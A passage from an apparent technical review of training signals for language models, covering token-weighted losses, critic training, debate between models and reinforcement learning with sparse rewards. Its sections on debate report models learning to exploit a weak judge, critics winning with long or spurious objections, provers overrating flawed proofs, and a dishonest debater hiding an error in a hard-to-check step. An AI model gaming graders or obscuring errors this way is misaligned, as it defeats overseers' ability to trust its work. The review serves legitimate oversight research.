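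Their remedy is to take the weights from a frozen copy of the original model. In the medical experiment, this gave an average accuracy of 35.8% over three tests, compared with 33.4% for equal weights. Training on only the half of the tokens to which the original model assigned the lowest probabilities gave 35.7%, while training on the other half gave 30.6%. Weighting by the frozen copy and training on the least probable half favour opposite kinds of token, but their averages were almost the same. This was a small experiment with an old model, but it shows that a benchmark average can be a poor guide to which errors the training has corrected.

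Frozen weights also don't solve the problem for a single improbable token. Suppose that only the right token's score changes, at a rate equal to its gradient, and that its probability starts at 0.01. These are the times it takes to reach 0.5:

| Weight on the token | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 5.6 |
| Its current probability | 108 |
| Its original probability, 0.01 | 558 |

If a token's weight is frozen, the push on that token stays weak even after it starts to become more probable. The benefit Wang and colleagues measured must therefore come from interactions among tokens through shared model parameters, which this calculation leaves out. They acknowledge that weighting tokens by their original probability can suppress necessary learning in specialised fields, and they propose a second version that selects tokens by rank and cumulative probability instead.

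### More data can make the weights unnecessary

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-Ground Tech Report*, describe a case where it is obvious which tokens matter most. They trained models to click on a computer screen by writing coordinates between 0 and 1,000. An error of one in the hundreds digit moves the click by a tenth of the screen's width or height, while the same error in the units digit moves it by a thousandth. Cross-entropy weights both digits equally, so the researchers gave them different weights. The results were extremely sensitive to the choice of weights, and the advantage disappeared as batch size and the amount of training data grew. They ended up using ordinary cross-entropy.

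There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that token $y$ follows a certain text with frequency $q(y)$, and that it has weight $m(y)$ when it does. The average weighted loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are

$$p(y) = \frac{m(y)\,q(y)}{\sum_u m(u)\,q(u)}.$$

If every token that could come next has the same weight, the weights cancel and $p(y) = q(y)$, as in ordinary training. This happens when the hundreds digit is given more weight, because the weight depends on the position and not on which digit is right. The extra weight can make the model learn that digit sooner, or favour it when the model can't learn everything, but with enough data and a large enough model, the result is the same. Fang and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, and Ruan and colleagues used a few thousand solutions for each model, so both studied conditions where weights should help most.

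Weights that depend on the token itself change the result, sometimes for the worse. Suppose that after "The patient is", the word "not" is right 60% of the time and "severely" 40%, and the model can't tell the two cases apart. If "not" has five times the weight because it is often decisive, the probability that minimizes the weighted loss is $3/(3+0.4)$, or 88%. The model will drop fewer negations, but it will also insert them where they don't belong. If the weights are instead the original model's probabilities, say 0.2 for "not" and 0.5 for "severely", the probability of "not" that minimizes the loss is only 37.5%, so the model will still prefer "severely" even though "not" is right more often. This problem disappears if the earlier text determines which word is right and the model can learn to use it.

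### Counting errors instead of averaging scores

LongEval comes closest to showing that extra weight corrects a decisive error, because all its questions ask for the same thing and a wrong number is always the same kind of mistake. Averages on the other benchmarks could rise because the model makes fewer decisive errors, follows the answer format better, or keeps more of its original ability.

A better test would be to train copies of one model on the same texts with different token weights and count each type of error in new outputs. For summaries of patients' notes, people could mark the negations, doses and severities that treatment depends on. One copy would train with equal weights on all tokens, and another with five times the weight on the marked tokens. A third would train only on the marked tokens, and a fourth only on the same number of random tokens. Larger weights can also act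 like a higher learning rate, so the researchers would need to tune the learning rate separately for each copy.

If dilution is the obstacle, putting extra weight on the marked tokens should reduce dropped negations more than equal weights do, and the advantage should grow with the length of the summaries. If the benefit comes from not training on the other tokens, the copy trained on random tokens should do about as well as the one trained on marked tokens. The comparison would also have to count negations that the model wrongly inserts, since too much weight could replace dropped negations with inserted ones. Repeating the comparison with ten times as much data would show whether the advantage lasts.

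Such a test needs many outputs because decisive errors can be rare. Researchers would need about 2,300 summaries from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dropped negations from 2% of summaries to 1%. They could easily miss that change in an average over all errors, which would move by at most one percentage point. Translation would be the easiest place to start, because translators already mark errors by type and severity.

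## Can a critic supply the signal that a score lacks?

Giving decisive tokens extra weight helps only if someone knows which tokens are decisive, and a critique can identify them. In critique-based training, a critic usually critiques a model's answer, the model (the actor) revises the answer, and a checker scores the revision. The critic can then train on that score, and the actor can train on the revision.

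An error can go uncorrected at any step. Like a human grader, a critic without the patient's notes can't know that a summary dropped a "not". A critic that has the notes may still overlook the omission or blame another sentence. The actor may misapply good advice, and the checker may pass a bad revision. The critic also learned to criticise from some training signal, so the errors it misses depend partly on what that signal revealed.

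### Three critiques of the same wrong answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, measured how much the content of a critique matters. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small open model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards and still failed all four attempts on about 29% of its training questions. They gave the model its failed answers with one of three types of critique and asked it to revise the answers.

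| Critique | Successful revisions | Questions repaired |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| "Incorrect", plus the right answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step critique | 36.5% | 55.4% |

The bare verdict contains no more information than a reward of zero, and the 7% repaired with it could be due to little more than extra attempts. Adding the right answer made no difference, which suggests that the model couldn't find the steps that lead to it. The step-by-step critiques helped far more, although only 60% of them counted as valid. But such a critique can explain part of the solution as well as locate the mistake, so the experiment doesn't show that locating the mistake would have been enough.

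The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect a large difference. Suppose a solution has $L$ steps with $S$ options each, and only one sequence of options is right. A model that learns only whether the whole sequence is right may need $S^L$ attempts. If each critique identifies the first wrong step, the number of attempts grows only as $S \times L$. If the critique also gives the right option for that step, the number grows only as $L$. With five steps and four options per step, the model needs at most 1,024, 16 and 6 attempts respectively. The two smaller figures assume that the critic always finds the first wrong step, which is the difficult part.

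### Finding an error and fixing it

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues reported that language models were poor at finding a mistake in a chain of reasoning but could often correct it once someone told them where it was. They used faulty solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model of that time, had written for logic and arithmetic tasks. Their result suggested that the main obstacle was the critic rather than the actor.

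Later models are much better at finding mistakes. ProcessBench tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, or recognise that there isn't one. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 61.9 out of 100 and a much smaller open reasoning model scored 68.8. Training the smaller model as a critic raised its score to 77.1.

Recognising that a solution is flawed is still easier than identifying the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both tasks, using solutions that experts had annotated. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at naming the error.

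The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem in 40% of these arguments, compared with 77% of flawed arguments in a more general set. Human experts matched the reference explanation in 26% of the hard cases, so some of the models' failures may reflect disagreement about what the error was. Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, but the difference between a right verdict and a right reason still matters for training, because a model rewarded for its verdict can earn the reward with faulty reasoning.

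### Rewarding critiques that lead to better answers

One way to train a critic is to show a judge two critiques of the same answer and reward the one it prefers. This favours critiques that look good, whether or not they help anyone fix the answer. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, propose rewarding a critique for its effect on the revision instead. Their method, RCO, has the actor write $M$ revisions $y_1, \dots, y_M$ of its original answer $y_0$ after reading critique $c$. The critique's reward is its "critique utility":

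$$\text{CU}(c) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{PS}(y_j, y_0),$$

where PS is 1 if a judge model prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The researchers used five revisions and had the judge compare each with the original twice, in both orders, because models often favour an answer for its position.

They trained five critics on dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and code, then had GPT-4 judge one revision for each critique. These are the average scores, as percentages, for three of the critics.

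| Critic | Before training | Preferences between critiques | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |

For the other two critics, RCO also scored higher than training on preferences between critiques. This is good evidence that a critique's usefulness differs from its appeal to a judge. But critique utility still depends on a judge's preference between two answers. If a revision reads better than the original but both omit the same "not", the critique gets full credit for the improvement, and the missing word doesn't affect its reward.

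### Rewarding verdicts and revisions

Where an answer key exists, a checker can replace the judge. RefCritic gives the critic one reward for its verdict on a solution and another for the revisions that follow:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda R_{\text{revision}}.$$

The verdict reward is 1 if the critic correctly judges whether the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise. If the answer is wrong and the critic judges it wrong, the revision reward is the share of eight revisions that reach the right answer. In all other cases it is 0. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the revision reward counts relative to the verdict reward.

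Tang and colleagues added the revision reward after finding that accurate verdicts could be little use. They fine-tuned a critic on about 10,000 critiques by a stronger model. The critic judged solutions to AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics competition, with 80.6% accuracy, but its critiques raised the actor's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often reached correct verdicts through poor reasoning, and its advice was often vague or just restated the problem.

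They then trained the critic with reinforcement learning, first on verdicts alone and then with the revision reward added. To see what the revision reward contributed, they also continued one run on verdicts alone. The table shows the actor's accuracy after one round of criticism and revision.

| Critic's training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 13.7% | 14.4% | 45.8% |
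| Imitation of critiques | 15.2% | 15.0% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward throughout | 21.7% | 19.6% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 23.0% | 21.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the gain came from training on verdicts, while the revision reward added one or two points. Better verdicts help revision directly, because the actor revises only the solutions the critic rejects. The critiques also grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, which may have helped the critic work through solutions more carefully.

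In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of a reward that depends only on the revision. The first gave 1 for a right revision and 0 for a wrong one, and the second subtracted the original answer's score from that. The third gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, but only 0.2 for leaving a right answer right. The first two rewards made the critics too reluctant to suggest changes, while the third made them so eager that they turned right answers into wrong ones.

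For example, suppose 66% of answers are right and the critic can't tell which. When it recommends a change, the actor fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones. Under the plain revision reward, leaving every answer alone gives an average reward of 0.66, and recommending a change to every answer gives 0.60. Under the reward that favours corrections, the averages are 0.13 and 0.17. Subtracting the original answer's score doesn't affect the choice, because the critique can't alter that score. A critic that can't recognise wrong answers therefore does best by treating all answers the same way, and the reward determines whether it recommends changing all of them or none.

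Critique-RL avoids this by training in two stages. The first rewards only correct verdicts. The second uses

$$R = R_{\text{revision}} + 0.2\, R_{\text{verdict}},$$

with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. Here the revision reward is 1 whenever the revised answer is right, including when the original was too. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 45.7% without a critic, 53.9% with a critic trained only on revision rewards and 58.4% with Critique-RL. Verdict accuracy was 71.4% for the critic trained only on revision rewards and 85.2% for Critique-RL.

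RCO, RefCritic and Critique-RL all keep the actor fixed while the critic trains. The final answers improve when the critic is available, but the actor's first attempts stay the same, so training hasn't corrected the actor's errors.

### What an answer key leaves out

A checker that only compares final answers doesn't reward the critic for identifying the real mistake. The table applies RefCritic's formula with $\lambda = 1$ to made-up cases. In the last two, the solution reaches the right answer through an invalid step, as when a model finds the larger solution of $x^2 = 5x$ by dividing both sides by $x$.

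| Final answer | Critique | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Finds the real mistake, and 6 of 8 revisions are right | 1.75 |
| Wrong | Blames a sound step, but 6 of 8 revisions are right | 1.75 |
| Right, by an invalid step | Objects to the step and judges the solution wrong | 0 |
| Right, by an invalid step | Finds no fault | 1 |

A critique that places the error in the wrong step can still succeed if the actor starts again and solves the problem another way. A critique that simply reveals the answer can succeed too. Tang and colleagues filtered such critiques out of the examples for the first stage of training, but the reward does not penalize them. In the last two cases, the reward discourages a valid objection. In Critique-RL, the critic judges each step as well as the final answer, so it could object to the division and still call the answer right, but the objection would not change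 its reward.

These rewards may still improve the critic in ways they don't measure. RefCritic used no labels for individual steps, but training raised its Qwen-based critic's score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, from 49.7 to 68.0. Judging whether an answer is right often involves finding the step where it went wrong. This result supports the view that models can improve on errors that training didn't score, at least when those errors usually lead to wrong answers.

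### Errors with a known location

People can give critics a more precise signal by inserting errors deliberately. In an early test in 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, then tested whether the critiques helped people find flaws, including ones that human writers had inserted to mislead readers. People found about 50% more flaws with the critiques than without them, according to an earlier version of a paper by Recchia and colleagues (2025).

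OpenAI went further with CriticGPT in 2024. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it during a review. People then ranked critiques of the code, partly by whether they caught the inserted bug, and OpenAI trained the critic using a reward model that predicted those rankings. The training signal could therefore distinguish a critique that found the known bug from one that blamed something else. However, the inserted bugs were limited to those the contractors thought of, and they may differ from the errors models make on their own. OpenAI found that people usually preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones on code with naturally occurring bugs, so the training carried over to some extent.

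CriticGPT also invented bugs. A critic that flags more possible errors misses fewer real ones but raises more false alarms. OpenAI could adjust this balance when generating critiques, and people working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than it did alone.

### Grading the critiques

For mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to list a proof's problems and give it a score. The score is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. If $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the critic's, the critic's initial reward was

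$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

This reward doesn't depend on whether the flaw a critic names is real. If a proof deserves 0 because it assumes its conclusion, a critic that gives it 0 for an imaginary arithmetic error still receives full reward.

The researchers therefore had experts grade a sample of critiques and trained another model to imitate those grades. This second grader checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Multiplying its grade $R_{\text{meta}}$ into the reward gives

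$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the critique has the required format. A critique with the right score and an imaginary flaw can now receive zero. After this training, the average quality of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. The same second grader measured that improvement, so part of it could come from the critic learning to satisfy the grader. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses a similar check, with instructions to look for correct labels that rest on incorrect explanations.

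Shao and colleagues also used the second grader to label new proofs without human help. For each proof, the critic writes several independent critiques, and the second grader checks every reported flaw. Suppose each critique catches a real flaw 30% of the time and invents one in 10% of sound proofs. With eight critiques, the chance of catching the real flaw rises to 94%, but 57% of sound proofs get at least one invented flaw. If the second grader dismisses 90% of invented flaws and 10% of real ones, the chance of catching the real flaw is still 92%, and the share of sound proofs left with an invented flaw falls to 8%.

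The second grader can check only the flaws that a critique reports. If no critique mentions a real flaw, perhaps because they all miss the same kind of error, the procedure labels the proof as correct, and the next round of training rewards the critic for passing it. In quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but experts may also find such flaws hard to spot.

The model that writes the proofs received a reward for criticising its own work honestly, too. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. The combined reward was

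$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\, R_{\text{score}} R_{\text{meta}}$$

for a response in the required format, where $s$ is now the separate critic's score for the proof. If a proof has a fatal flaw, admitting it accurately earns 0.24, while claiming that the proof is perfect earns nothing. An accurately assessed perfect proof earns 1, so the model still does best by fixing the flaw. Human experts graded the final model's best proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition at 118 out of 120. That is good evidence that the whole system can produce sound proofs when it has a great deal of computing time, but it doesn't show how much the grading of critiques contributed.

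### From a critique to individual tokens

To correct the actor's own errors, a critique has to change the actor's weights. Critique-GRPO (Zhang et al., 2025) does this by training on revised answers. When every answer to a question is wrong, the actor would learn nothing from ordinary GRPO, so Critique-GRPO has it revise its answers using critiques. Some revisions are then added to the group, correct ones first. If eight answers are wrong and one added revision is right, the mean reward is 1/9. This version doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.89 and each original answer gets −0.11. Training then makes the actor more likely to produce the revision when it sees only the question.

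On Qwen3-8B, this raised average accuracy over eight reasoning benchmarks by about 4.5 percentage points compared with GRPO. When the model wrote its own critiques, it gained 16.7 points on AIME 2024, equivalent to five of the 30 problems.

Critique-GRPO also changes how strongly each token of a revision affects the weights. Where GRPO uses the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, it uses

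$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p + \gamma},$$

where $p$ is the token's current probability without the critique and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Differentiating with respect to the token's logit gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z} = \frac{\gamma\, p\,(1-p)}{(p+\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, for example, the push is 0.009 for a token with a probability of 0.9, 0.225 at 0.1, and 0.010 at 0.001. Training therefore concentrates on tokens to which the actor gives a low but not tiny probability. A word from the critique that the actor would almost never have written gets only a weak push. An unusual phrase can get a strong push even if it has nothing to do with the mistake.

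Another technique, self-distillation, uses the critique more directly. It runs the model on the same text with and without the critique in its prompt, then trains the model without the critique to match the token probabilities it produces with the critique. Suppose a summary describes a narrowed heart valve, and the critique points out that the notes describe the narrowing as "moderate". Without the critique, the model gives "severe" a probability of 0.70 and "moderate" 0.20. With it, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.90. The gradient of the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities is +0.65 on the logit of "severe" and −0.70 on that of "moderate". Gradients are near zero for words whose probabilities the critique barely changes.

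This turns one sentence of feedback into a strong signal at the decisive token, without anyone marking the token by hand. But the size of the signal depends on how strongly the critique influences the model. If the critic misreads the notes and the model follows the critique, training reinforces the wrong word just as strongly.

### A critic that wins by finding flaws

Debate gives the critic a direct incentive to object. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a less capable judge. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending it. In a simpler version, one model proposes an answer and another criticises it.

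In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this simpler version on programming problems and on grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. They compared debate with a procedure that had no critic, in which the model that proposed the answer also defended it. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. They also examined how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the arguments for itself.

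| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked: no critic → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped mainly by making judges accept fewer wrong answers, the kind of mistake that hides errors in training. In one problem, a program had to build a tree from $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes added up to $s$. The program rejected impossible requests only when $s$ was less than $n$, although the smallest possible total is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and the example $n = 3$, $s = 3$, where the smallest total is 5. The judge checked this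 and rejected the program.

In one case where debate failed, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for $n = 0$. The judge dismissed the objection, wrongly claiming that the program handled $n = 0$ separately. As a result, the verdict, and any reward based on it, did not reflect the error the critic had found.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's objections. They also conclude that a single critique gives most of the benefit, since further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. However, they tested only five pairings, which is too few to establish a general rule, and they labelled answers without training a model on the labels.

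### Training against the judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models this way. A model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash solved mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the answers without access to the answer key. In one run the judge worked alone. In another, the model that solved the problems also acted as a critic, and the judge read its critique before voting eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

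When the judge worked alone, its approval rose while the model's accuracy fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training with the answer key. The run with the critic used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions, so slower training could explain some of the delay in the decline.

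The critic's reward depends on convincing the judge, which it can do without finding a real flaw. In early runs, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but it also kept critics from explaining complicated flaws. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

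A critic may not need this training to be useful. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, generated many solutions and critiques for each problem and selected those that did best with a weak judge. On programming problems, choosing the solution the judge rated highest reduced accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this effect, and selecting the strongest critiques gave no detectable further benefit. The critics had no private space for reasoning, so they sometimes listed several false flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge was less likely to accept it. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and selecting among finished answers can't show what a critic would learn over many rounds of training.

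Debate over final answers also fails, as an answer key does, to penalize bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had to decide whether the answer was correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached right answers through nonsensical steps, so a critic could refute the reasoning without showing that the answer was wrong. They suggest grading each part of a solution against a marking scheme instead.

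### Flaws that no judge can find

A more serious objection to debate is that a dishonest model can hide its error. Barnes raised this objection in 2020, according to Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026). A model can break a false claim into many smaller ones and put the error in one that is easy to state but extremely hard to refute, perhaps because it depends on a difficult calculation about large numbers. The critic may know that the conclusion is false without being able to show which part is wrong.

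Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is false, but neither the critic nor the judge can tell which without a long investigation. A judge with time to investigate only ten steps, chosen at random, will miss the error 90% of the time. The critic can truthfully say that each step has a 99% chance of being right, which sounds like an endorsement. Training would then reward the model for writing such arguments, and human reviewers would have the same difficulty as the judge.

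Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a different form of debate in response. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses the claim where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the debate continues from there. The estimator does well as long as its probabilities are accurate, so it doesn't have to locate the flaw.

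The theory behind this method requires that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the main one. The 100-step argument doesn't meet this requirement. Its conclusion is certain if every step is certain, but if each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is only 37%. Honest models therefore have to find arguments that don't depend on every step being right, and they may not be able to find one for some true claims.

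Guan and Hou tried to train this kind of debate with two copies of a model with one billion weights, on questions about long passages. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative answers, and debate did not produce reliable reasoning. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size isn't the only reason, because the theory assumes that both models find nearly optimal strategies and training doesn't guarantee that. The criticism is fair, but an experiment with such small models provides little evidence about whether larger ones could learn those strategies.

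## Does an error get corrected once the signal reveals it?

Better graders and critics can remove an error only if it persists because the training signal doesn't reveal it. Some errors persist even though the signal reveals them every time. The gradient may be too small or point the wrong way, the model may never produce a right answer for training to reinforce, or its architecture may make the right behaviour hard or impossible to learn.

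### A large loss and a tiny gradient

In a star-graph puzzle, several paths lead out from a start node, and the model has to write the one that reaches a given end node. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the smallest version, with two paths of three nodes each. If the edges are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, the start node is 3 and the end node is 0, the answer is 3, 6, 0. The only hard step is choosing 6 over 7, because after that a single edge leads from 6 to 0.

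Their model consists almost entirely of two attention layers. The probability it gives to a node is the share of attention on that node. In the solution they study, the last position of the prompt attends to the position before it, which holds the end node, 0. The second layer then finds 0 in the list of edges and retrieves the token before it, 6. All the nonzero weights in this solution are proportional to a number γ, and a larger γ makes the attention sharper.

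This solution gets the hard step right but the easy step wrong. In Huang and colleagues' simplified setup, the token one place back is still 0 after the model has written 6, so the model writes 6 again instead of 0. They show that the loss on this step grows like γ. They also claim that its gradient shrinks like $e^{-\gamma}$, which would leave the error uncorrected.

Attention over just two positions is enough to check the claim. If the wrong position has a score of γ and the right one has a score $s = 0$, the right position's share of the attention and the derivative of that share are

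$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p) \approx e^{-\gamma}.$$

So sharp attention does respond very little to a change in its scores. But the loss is $-\log p$, and its derivative has an extra factor of $1/p$:

$$\frac{d(-\log p)}{ds} = -\frac{1}{p}\,p(1-p) = -(1-p) \approx -1.$$

The extra factor grows like $e^{\gamma}$ and cancels the shrinkage. The paper's proof omits this growth because it rests on the assumption that every factor apart from the softmax derivative grows no faster than a power of γ. More simply, if the loss rises by one whenever γ rises by one, its slope in that direction is about one, so the gradient can't be close to zero.

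The claim does hold if a separate output layer limits how large the loss can get. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer are $3(2p-1)$, so they lie between −3 and 3. The table gives the size of the gradient on the right position's score for both designs.

| γ | Loss, no output layer | Gradient | Loss, output layer | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.88 | 2.4 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 3.0 | 0.038 |
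| 10 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 0.00026 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 0.00000001 |

With the output layer, the loss reveals the error, since it would be only 0.05 if the attention were on the right position. Yet the attention scores get almost no gradient, and at large γ their gradient becomes too small even for Adam to compensate. The output layer still has a large gradient, so training can lower the loss by making the model less confident without moving its attention. This differs from Corollary 3.7, where the gradient vanishes only because it is averaged over a long text.

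Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once, with a separate output for each. It changes how the first layer learns to attend to the previous position, but the trapped error remains, because it is part of the solution that multi-token prediction leads to in this analysis.

At the start of training, the second layer spreads its attention evenly over all ten positions. Under ordinary next-token training, the target is 6, which appears among the edges but never in the place just before the last position. The gradient therefore shifts the first layer's attention away from that place. Multi-token prediction adds a second target, the end node, which the first layer must predict alone in the simplified model. The end node is always just before the last position, so this gradient shifts the first layer's attention toward the correct place from the beginning.

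The proof for next-token training covers only the first step from weights of zero, and the one for multi-token prediction applies to layers trained one after the other. The experiments are more convincing. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, next-token training left accuracy at 50%, while predicting one extra token raised it to 100%. The benefit varies between tasks. On logic puzzles where the solver must find values that satisfy a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% with seven predicted tokens, but on arithmetic puzzles it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

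The ordinary loss did reveal the wrong choice, since a model that gives two paths equal probability has a loss of 0.69 at that token, while one that gives the correct path nearly all the probability has a loss near zero. In a larger experiment with five paths, ordinary training brought accuracy on the training graphs to 97%, but accuracy on new graphs was 20%, the same as chance. The model had apparently corrected its errors on the training graphs by memorising the answers.

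### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning can fail earlier, before rewards produce any gradient. If every sampled answer is wrong and the verifier correctly rejects each one, all the advantages are zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) study this case in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using star graphs with ten paths of ten nodes each. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, which could reason in writing before it answered. It never found a right path in its groups of five attempts.

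They tried a plain version of GRPO and three methods that ought to cope better with sparse rewards:

- VinePPO estimates the value of each step by restarting the model before and after it and comparing how often the restarts succeed. All the restarts failed, so every difference was zero.
- Progress Rewards makes the same comparison but has another model, the prover, continue from each step. With provers that solved about 65% and 85% of these graphs, 50% to 60% of the steps received a nonzero advantage. The model still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters.
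- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right. The method put very large weights on failed answers, which made training unstable, and stabilising it did not lead to a single success.

All four methods worked on graphs with three paths of three nodes, where the model was right about 20% of the time at the start. The failure of Progress Rewards is the most informative, because its signal did distinguish between steps. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers differed too much from the model. A step can help a prover that is able to continue from it without helping the model being trained.

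Adding easier examples solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. When half the training graphs had five paths of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large graphs as well. Even easier graphs did not help. With two paths of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches, and with five paths of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. But mixing all the sizes worked, so it wasn't necessary to know the right difficulty in advance.

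The prover that solved about 65% of the large graphs had trained only on graphs with five paths of five nodes. Training had therefore corrected most of the failures on large graphs without ever rewarding the prover for solving one. This supports the view that models improve on errors nobody scored, though the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

### Lucky answers, restarts and teachers

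A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is only slightly better off than one that never succeeds, because a group of eight attempts will include a success only 0.8% of the time. When a success does occur, it gets the strongest possible reinforcement, even if it was a lucky guess.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the effects of such successes in an experiment that trained a model on one mathematics problem at a time, including ten that the original model had failed in all eight trial attempts. Some of these hard problems improved the model's accuracy on other questions, but many reduced it, sometimes to below where it started. In one case the model wrote only "40" in response to a geometry problem and received full reward because 40 was right. Easy and medium problems had steadier effects, and training on those two groups together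 gave better results than training on the full set.

A common way to deal with groups whose answers all pass or all fail is to discard them and sample more. This costs time and leaves the hardest problems unsolved. In a comparison by Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, it required about three batches of answers for every training step. Their own method restarts the model partway through one of its failed answers. Let $p_0$ be the chance of success from the beginning and $q(h)$ the chance after a partial answer $h$. Then

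$$p_0 = \mathbb{E}_h[q(h)],$$

where the average is over the partial answers that the model writes. At least one of them must be as good a starting point as the beginning. If $p_0$ is 0.001 and the model restarts from a point where $q$ is 0.02, the expected number of attempts until a success falls from 1,000 to 50. If $p_0$ is exactly zero, however, $q$ is zero for every partial answer that the model can write, and restarting can't help.

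Hu and colleagues restarted from the partial answer in which the model was least uncertain about its next tokens. Uncertainty is a fairly weak guide to later success, with a rank correlation of −0.23. They also tested a bonus for right answers that differ from earlier right answers. The table gives the average results for Qwen3-1.7B on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 16 |
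|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| With restarts | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| With the novelty bonus | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| With both | 52.0% | 73.2% |

Restarts alone achieved very little. Most of the gain came from the novelty bonus, which applies only to problems the model already solves at least sometimes.

A stronger model can supply what the student never produces. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, use a teacher only on questions where all the student's answers fail. The teacher helps in two ways. It first rates each token $y_t$ of the failed answers, which gives that token the advantage

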